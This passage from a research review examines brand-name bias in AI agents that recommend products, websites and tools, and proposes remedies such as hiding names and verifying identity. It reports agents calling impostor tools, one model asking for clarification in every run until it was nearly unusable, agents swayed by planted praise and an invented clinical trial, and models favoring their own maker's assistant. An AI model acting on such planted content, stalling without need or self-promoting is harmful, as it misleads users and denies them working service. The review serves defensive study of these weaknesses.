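|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.43 | 4.17 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 4.48 | 4.42 | 0.067 |
| 500 | 4.496 | 4.481 | 0.015 |

If two products have the same rating from ten reviews each, the agent has good reason to prefer the brand with the better record, but that record is almost irrelevant when each product has 500 reviews.

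The value of k should be smaller for a brand whose products vary more in quality, because the brand's name is weaker evidence about any one of them. Under the usual statistical assumptions, k is the variance of individual reviews of a product divided by the variance of true quality among the brand's products. If reviews of one product have a standard deviation of 1 star, and the true averages of the brand's products have a standard deviation of about 0.22 stars, the variances are 1 and about 0.05, so k is about 20.

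An agent can misjudge the average quality of a brand's products, give that average too much weight, or apply it to the wrong kind of product. Its reliance on a name is therefore calibrated only if the name predicts quality, the agent gives the name less weight as evidence about the item arrives, and the agent uses the name only where it is relevant to the choice.

### Preferred sources and the quality of their items

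Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether names predict quality. They compared each website's preference score with how well its items, selected or not, met users' requirements. The table shows the correlation for the 10, 20 or 30 websites that appeared most often for each model.

| | 10 websites | 20 websites | 30 websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
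| Hotels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Academic papers | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

With 20 websites, the correlation was positive for every model in all three kinds of search, so the models' preferences contain information about which websites tend to have suitable items. In shopping and hotel searches, the correlation weakened as less common websites were added. The models may know less about those websites, but the websites' scores are also based on fewer comparisons and are noisier.

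A high correlation shows that a model puts websites in roughly the right order, but not that it is calibrated, because the model could still react far too strongly to small differences between them. The preference scores also come from pairs of items that met the same requirements. If an agent can see that two items are equally suitable, the average of each website's other items should no longer matter, except as a clue to qualities that the user didn't mention or the listing leaves unclear. In shopping, part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between shops and social or video sites.

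A preference that depends on who made the model is harder to defend. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Anthropic's models named Claude, the company's own assistant, in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant. Other companies' models named it in 15%. Claude's quality is the same whichever model recommends it, so at least one of these rates must be too high or too low.

Models' ratings of news outlets agree fairly well with experts' ratings. It's still unclear whether a known name is good evidence of security, because the studies of app permissions and software packages didn't compare the safety of famous and obscure software.

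### Giving way to evidence

In Chu and Hou's trials with identical products, the known brand always won. This is compatible with calibration, because an agent that has to pick one product should pick the one with the highest estimate, however small its lead.

The rating advantage an unknown brand needed to draw level, about 0.075 stars, is more informative. Each product in the identical set had 5,000 reviews. If the head-to-head comparisons used the same number and the known brand really is 0.4 stars better on average, its record would be worth less than 0.002 stars with k at 20. For the record to be worth 0.075 stars, k × 0.4 would have to equal 5,000 × 0.075, which makes k about 940. In that case, the models gave the brand name as much weight as more than 900 extra reviews of the product. If the known brand were a full star better, k would still have to be 375.

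This calculation is rough, partly because Chu and Hou tested no rating advantage between 0 and 0.1 stars. But it shows that a name can have far too much weight even when a slightly higher rating is enough to override it.

The calculation also assumes that the reviews are accurate. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a higher rating raised the probability of choosing a product by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models. Yet customer ratings often correspond poorly to more objective measures of quality. Collecting more reviews averages out individual quirks but not errors that reviewers share, such as an inability to tell whether a sunscreen works. A brand name may therefore deserve some weight even after thousands of reviews, and an agent can also err by disregarding it too soon.

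In live searches, agents often did not reduce the weight they gave a name by enough. They frequently passed over the better item when a website they avoided offered it, and some kept most of their preference for a shop even when both listings stated the same price.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) examines how past visibility and new evidence combine in AI search. It tracked repeated answers to the same questions and estimated each brand's chance of a mention from its history:

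estimated chance = (earlier mentions + 0.1) / (earlier runs + 2).

This has the same form as the quality estimate above, with a starting average of 0.05 that counts as two runs. The table shows how often the next answer mentioned the brand, depending on the brand's history and whether its own website appeared in that run.

| Engine and brand's history | Website did not turn up | Website turned up |
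|---|---|---|
| GPT, estimated chance below 10% | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| GPT, estimated chance at least 50% | 32.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini, estimated chance below 10% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini, estimated chance at least 50% | 28.7% | 86.2% |

The effects of brand history and current evidence added together. Whether history mattered less when the website turned up depends on the measure. For GPT, the gap between brands with a strong history and those without grew from 31 to 57 percentage points, but the odds advantage of a strong history shrank from about 52 times to about 14 times.

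These figures describe how the engines behave but don't measure whether they are calibrated. The appearance of a brand's website is weak evidence that its products are good, and a brand may have a strong history because it suits the question.

### Relevance to the choice

A brand's average is useful only if it covers the kind of product and the quality the user cares about. Models often favor brands accordingly. Khan and colleagues found that models favored a medical journal for papers on health but not for papers on computer vision, and favored an electronics shop much more for electronics than for groceries.

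They do less well on a distinction that matters in the economics of reputation. Klein and Leffler expect firms to invest most in their names where buyers can't easily judge quality before paying. A calibrated agent should therefore rely less on the brand for goods that are easy to compare. Chu and Hou treat USB cables and AA batteries as such goods, in contrast to skincare:

| Invented brand's wins against the known brand | Cables and batteries | Skincare |
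|---|---|---|
| Identical specifications | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 55.6% | 64.3% |
| Lower price (smallest cut tested) | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| More reviews (smallest increase tested) | 76.9% | 79.7% |

The models relied on the name at least as much for cables and batteries. This isn't a clear failure, because battery life and cable safety are also hard to judge from a listing. But it suggests that the models didn't reduce their reliance much when products were easier to compare.

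A known name can also be relevant to one part of a decision but not another. A shop's name is a reasonable clue to a price if the listing omits it, but not if the listing states it. Similarly, a messaging app's record of delivering messages reliably is no reason to let it look through the user's photos.

### When the name may not be genuine

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm they are dealing with. Without that assumption, the collateral no longer deters cheating, because an impostor who sells a fake under a famous name risks someone else's reputation. In their model, a firm caught cheating also cannot return to the same industry under a new name, whereas an online fraudster can register another domain.

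An agent should therefore separate the safety of the brand from the chance that the name is genuine:

expected safety = a·g + (1 − a)·f.

Here a is the probability that the name is genuine, g is the probability of a safe outcome if it is, and f is the probability of a safe outcome if it isn't.

Suppose a famous vendor is safe 99.9% of the time, an impostor is never safe, and there is a 90% chance that the name is genuine. The chance that the vendor is safe is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0, or about 90%. An unknown vendor that is safe 97% of the time, and whose identity the agent has verified, is the better choice. The famous name is safer only when the chance that it is genuine exceeds 0.97/0.999, or about 97.1%.

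Even if the famous vendor were safe every time, its expected safety would be only 0.90 because its identity is in doubt. Fraudsters also prefer names that people trust, so the brands with the best records may be the ones they impersonate most often.

Checking a domain's ownership can remove most of the doubt. In Mashood and Nabeel's experiment, when models could look up registration records, more than 99% of the domains they accepted as a brand's own were genuine. Setting a to 0.99 raises the famous vendor's expected safety to 0.989, above that of the unknown vendor. The 99% figure would be lower where impostors are more common than they were in the test.

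### How an accurate prior can shut out new firms

In the earlier invented case with ten reviews, the better-known brand's product has an estimate of 4.43. A new firm enters the market, and the agent assumes an average of 4.0 because that is typical of brands it doesn't know. If the first ten customers all give the new product five stars, its estimate is (80 + 50)/30, or 4.33, which is still lower. It needs 16 five-star reviews to move ahead.

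If agents make most of the purchases, the new firm may never get those reviews. Each agent has made the best choice for its own user, but buyers as a group never find out that the new product is better. A buyer who tried it would take a small risk, while most of the benefit would go to later buyers.

Monaco and colleagues consider a ranking fair if pages with equal content get equal rank. A calibrated agent would break this rule whenever a name carried information that the page didn't. Whether it should do so depends partly on whose interests come first. An agent that works only for its user should use an accurate prior, but an unknown seller with an equally good product can reasonably object to ranking lower because of what other unknown firms have done.

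In Klein and Leffler's model, a new firm can't win customers by charging less, because buyers take a price below the premium as a sign that the firm plans to cheat. It has to build its own collateral, for example by giving away samples or advertising heavily. A language model can't have learned about spending after its training ended, although a web search may reveal it. The models that Chu and Hou tested were more open to discounts than the buyers in this theory, since a price cut of about 7% brought an invented brand level with a known one.

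Chu and Hou ran 1,414 trials in which some invented brands cited clinical evidence and others didn't. The models never recommended the ones that didn't. A new firm with nothing to cite could therefore lose to less scrupulous newcomers as well as to a famous brand.

### Feedback through training data

A preference for known names could strengthen itself. If agents choose a brand more often, it gains customers who write about it, and the next generation of models learns from that text. Developers may also train models on records of earlier agents' choices, which would pass on the preference more directly. Song and colleagues raise this possibility, and Monaco and colleagues say that AI search engines could feed such a loop.

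Some findings support individual steps. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reasons that if recommendations depended only on how often brands occur in training text, they would be more concentrated among a few brands than the brands' actual sizes are. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), after ten rounds, simulated shoppers had given a product 468 likes under the name Neutrogena and 332 under the invented name Neutrovia. The simulation offered the product equally often under both names. If it had promoted products with more likes, as many websites do, the gap would probably have widened.

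Song and colleagues also found stronger preferences in newer models from the Qwen and Llama families. Across the 12 websites they examined most closely, the average size of the preference score was about 12 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 19 for the newer Qwen3.5-27B. A feedback loop would produce this trend, but so could better knowledge of the websites or a change in training methods.

One reply to the concern about new firms is that many people want known brands. Monaco and colleagues accept that favoring them may match what the average consumer expects. When a user asks for a trusted brand, an agent that picks a known one is following the request. If the user states no preference, the agent is guessing, and the same guess made for millions of people affects the market much more than one shopper's habit does.

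Another reply is that models don't always pick the most famous brand. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, models named Doritos when asked for a snack brand, but chose KIND, a maker of snack bars, when asked which to pick. A loop might therefore promote specialists over market leaders. It could still narrow the market, because the models also tended to agree on their picks. The most common brand received 76% of answers when the researchers asked for a brand in a category, and 60% to 69% when they asked other questions, such as which brand to pick.

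None of these works follows brands through a real market from an agent's recommendations to the training of a later model, so evidence for the whole loop is also missing. Monaco and colleagues didn't compare AI search with ordinary search engines either, so their audit can't show whether small brands fare worse in AI search than they already did on Google. A direct test would follow similar new brands after agents began recommending some of them. It would check whether the recommended brands gained more sales and mentions than the others, and whether the next models then preferred them when the products were equally good.

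## Ways to reduce reliance on names

Developers can tell an agent to ignore names, retrain the model, hide names while the agent compares options, or check who is behind each name. Shops and registries can also change how they present listings. Some of these remedies remove useful knowledge along with the bias. Telling the agent to ignore names is the easiest remedy to apply, but it has the weakest results.

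### Instructions

In their experiment with real news articles, Khan and colleagues told agents not to favor any outlet. The instruction had little effect, and sometimes the agents chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often than before.

Instructions worked better when they gave the agent a specific criterion. The same researchers had models choose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritize price. Telling it to prioritize delivery raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%, though price then had less effect on its choices. Few of these sellers are widely known, so the experiment doesn't show that stating a criterion would outweigh a famous name.

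Song and colleagues tried two instructions to counter the models' assumption that a favored shop is cheap. In one, they told the model that a product's web address has nothing to do with its price, and in the other, that the shop it avoided usually has low prices. The table shows how often each model then chose a product from the preferred shop over an equally suitable one from the avoided shop.

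| Model | No instruction | Shop and price are unrelated | Avoided shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The first instruction changed almost nothing. The second lowered the figure by 7 to 23 points, but it replaced one assumption about a shop with another. Giving Qwen3.5-27B the same price for both products had barely changed its preference, but telling it that the other shop is cheap lowered that preference by 22.5 points, probably because this gave the model a new reason to choose that shop.

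A developer who used the second instruction widely would need to know which shops each model avoids, and would mislead the agent whenever the claim was false. Rewording instructions can also move a bias elsewhere. When Blankenstein and colleagues rewrote the standing instructions in their tool-choice experiment, the models favored different tools but were still biased.

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* reports a more encouraging result. It rewrote weaker job candidates' résumés to include famous names, such as a degree from MIT or a senior job at Google. A defensive prompt raised the share of GPT-4o's decisions that stayed the same after the rewriting from 89% to 98%. However, the famous names were claims in the text, which a model may discount more easily than its own associations with a shop.

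### Rebalancing the training data

Training can weaken a preference without adding a claim to every request. Song and colleagues repeated their training experiment with real shops, pairing Amazon with eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. Amazon had the better product in half the pairs in the balanced version of the data, and in only 20% in the reversed version. The table shows how often the models chose Amazon after training when the products were equally suitable. Each range covers the three rival shops.

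| Model | Before training | After balanced training | After reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.1% to 60.5% | 49.7% to 51.8% | 23.8% to 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% to 56.8% | 50.2% to 51.9% | 23.3% to 24.8% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 58.0% to 62.7% | 51.0% to 51.1% | 17.7% to 19.3% |

Balanced training brought every comparison close to an even split. Reversed training overshot and created a strong preference against Amazon, so a developer can't safely correct a bias just by making the less favored shop win more often in training.

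These preferences were mild to begin with, and all three models are small. The experiment doesn't show whether balancing the data for four shops would affect the hundreds of others an agent encounters, or whether it would remove a preference as strong as the 96% in the previous table. This remedy also requires training the model, which most companies that build agents on commercial models can't do.

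Balanced data also teaches the model that a shop's name gives no information about its products. If one shop's products do meet requirements more often, the model loses a useful clue when a listing is incomplete.

An even split in a model's choices may also hide a weak preference that shows mainly in the model's probabilities, like the university effects that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore check its probabilities as well as its choices.

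### Comparing options without their names

Hiding names works on any model, because the agent can't respond to a name it doesn't see or infer. The comparison step needs only the description, price and other evidence. A separate program can keep the list of names and restore them afterwards.

Removing names reliably takes some care. For their replayed searches, Song and colleagues listed each website's names and abbreviations. Their program replaced names that are also ordinary words, such as "Target" and "Apple," only when they were capitalized. It then searched the edited text again and discarded any input that still contained the name. It also removed the web addresses.

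Hiding names only weakened the models' preferences. Clues in the text can still reveal a name, as they often did on product pages after Monaco and colleagues removed the names. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) gives examples from company reports. One edited passage still mentioned a chip project's partners, which narrowed down which company it could be. In a group of passages about good financial results, models identified the company correctly even after the named entities were swapped.

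Names also influence human reviewers. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. They also cite evidence that reviewers often recognize senior authors anyway. Hiding names can therefore reduce the advantage of being well known even when reviewers identify some authors, though the most famous people may lose the least of that advantage.

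The other drawback of anonymizing text is lost information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in finance in *Anonymization and Information Loss*. They had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimate the risk that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. The model also read two anonymous versions of each transcript, one with placeholders and one rewritten by a language model to remove identifying details. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.

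The original transcripts gave the best predictions, and scores from the anonymized transcripts added no reliable information beyond the original scores. Wu, Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs may signal collapse at a struggling retailer but disciplined cost control at a profitable technology company, and the two announcements look the same once the name and the number are removed.

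With both methods, nearly 60% of the loss came from cases where the model cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. The rest came from cases where it overlooked a relevant passage or relied on a different one.

A simple formula estimates how much hiding names costs. If the anonymous score contains nothing useful that the original lacks, then

predictive power kept = ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and predictive power is the share of the variation in outcomes that a score explains. With a correlation of 0.8, the anonymous version keeps 64% of the original's predictive power. The assumption fails if the name misleads the model, because hiding it could then improve the prediction.

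The finance figures probably overstate how much performance a shopping agent would lose by hiding brand names, since both finance methods also removed information such as numbers and places. Restoring either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered much more of the original score than restoring the places did. A shopping agent can hide brand names and still keep prices, ratings and quantities, so it should lose less.

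More thorough anonymization removes more information. Placeholders left the company identifiable in about 67% of cases, compared with 9% for rewriting, but rewriting can change the evidence. For a product page, a developer would have to check that the rewritten text still contains every feature the user asked about.

### Checking who is behind a name

Hiding names while the agent compares options doesn't protect the user from an impostor, whose listing may look better than the genuine one. The agent still needs to check who will receive the user's money or data.

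Checking a website's registration records helps, but models that did so still rejected between a fifth and a third of the brands' genuine domains. A strict check would therefore exclude some honest sellers, especially those using lesser-known domains.

Software publishers can sign a package by using a secret key to compute a signature from its contents, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. The check fails if someone has altered the package or signed it with a different key. A valid signature doesn't show that the software is safe, and it identifies a company only if a trusted record links the key to that company. Anbiaee and colleagues note that package systems now avoid relying on familiar names and instead tie software to authenticated publishers, signatures or public logs of releases.

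The Model Context Protocol had no equivalent requirement in its June 2025 revision, which Anbiaee and colleagues were still citing in July 2026. It didn't require a verified provider identity that applied across servers. They suggest several additions:

- a signed list of each provider's tools;
- a permanent identifier that includes the provider;
- a digital fingerprint of each tool's parameters, which would reveal later changes.

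The program that runs the agent would enforce these checks, so they wouldn't depend on the model's judgment. Anbiaee and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

Their other results show why a cautious model isn't enough. They increased the number of impostor tools from one to ten, each with the genuine tool's name and description but unsuitable parameters. The share of runs in which GPT-5.4 called an impostor's tool rose from 0% to 34%. Claude Sonnet 5 never called one, but the share in which it asked the user for clarification rose from 22% to 100%. An impostor could therefore make a cautious agent almost unusable even if the agent never calls its tools.

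### Changing how tools are listed and chosen

A registry can also make names and advertising matter less by presenting the relevant facts more clearly. Wang tested this with pairs of tools in which one could do the job and the other had too low a limit. In one version, both descriptions were ordinary prose, and the weaker tool's included praise. In another, the limits appeared in separate labeled fields and the praise was removed. The table shows how often two small OpenAI models chose the capable tool.

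| Task | Limits of the two tools | GPT-5.4-nano, prose | GPT-5.4-nano, fields only | GPT-5.4-mini, prose | GPT-5.4-mini, fields only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a 300 MB file | 5 MB, 2 GB | 28% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Find 15 sources | 5, 20 results | 43% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Invite 40 people | 5, 100 attendees | 58% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Email 120 people | 3, 500 recipients | 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

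On average, GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices rose from 49% to 88%. The figure was 75% when the sales text remained beside the labeled fields, and 84% when the listings were in prose without praise, so the model could compare the limits fairly well once the praise was gone. Removing the praise may therefore achieve most of the benefit even if a registry can't put every listing into fields.

Disclosing commercial ties was less dependable. In an earlier exploratory experiment with five models, a "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four models but by only 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners affected only Claude.

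Providers are unlikely to give up praise voluntarily. Wang estimates that combining four kinds of praise multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23 with GPT-5.4-nano. If only one of two otherwise equal tools uses this praise, its share of requests rises from 1/2 to 23/24, a gain of about 92%. Its provider therefore benefits unless adding the praise costs more than the extra requests are worth. If both tools use it, their shares return to 1/2 and neither provider gains anything for the expense. A registry can end this competition by removing the praise.

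Labeled fields help only if the facts in them are true, and Wang did not test a way to verify them. The experiment tested advertising rather than familiar names. Clearer facts should make agents rely less on names, but showing this would require repeating the test with famous and unknown providers.

Blankenstein and colleagues stopped the main model from choosing among equivalent tools. A smaller model listed the tools that could do the job, and a program picked one of them at random. Of the tools the smaller model listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. The method spread GPT-4.1 mini's selections much more evenly across equivalent tools.

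Random choice is fair to providers, but it discards any knowledge that one service is more reliable than another. It can also help impostors. If one genuine tool and nine convincing copies all pass the filter, the user reaches the genuine provider only 10% of the time. The agent therefore has to check each tool's identity before choosing at random.

### A combined procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that combines these remedies. Experiments have tested some of the steps separately, but not the whole sequence.

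1. **Establish identity.** Software outside the model checks the domain's owner, the package's signature or the tool's provider. It removes options that use a name without proof. An unknown seller with a verified identity stays in.
2. **Compare the evidence without names.** The program hides names and addresses, removes unsupported praise, and puts prices, features and limits into the same fields for every option. It marks missing facts as missing and varies the order. The agent then removes options that fail the user's requirements and scores the rest.
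3. **Add reputation as a stated and limited factor.** The program restores the names and calculates

   final score = e + c·r.

Here e is the evidence score out of 100, r is a rating of the seller's record from 0 to 1, and c is the most that a good record can add. The agent tells the user when reputation changed the result. The developer regularly swaps names on identical options to check that the effect stays within c.

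Suppose c is 4, a well-known brand has a record of 0.75, and a new seller gets a neutral 0.5. If both products score 82 on the evidence, the known brand wins by 85 to 84. If the new seller's product scores 84 and the known brand's still scores 82, the new seller wins by 86 to 85. No difference in reputation can overcome an evidence lead of more than 4 points.

The limit on how much a brand name can influence an agent's choice should depend on the decision. It could be higher when a listing omits facts that the seller's record helps to predict, or when the user asks for a trusted brand. It could be zero when an app requests data it doesn't need.

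Existing experiments support parts of the first two steps, but strict identity checks for tools have not been tested. Neither has the third step, including how to obtain a fair reputation rating and how large c should be. An ordinary program should do the calculation, because a model that sees the names might not respect the limit.

Comparing evidence first also gives sellers more to gain from false evidence. In Chu and Hou's experiment, an invented clinical trial usually let an unknown skincare brand beat a famous one. With names hidden, the agent couldn't use a seller's poor record to doubt such a claim. The second step should therefore count a clinical trial or a capacity limit only when the agent or the registry can trace it to a source other than the seller.
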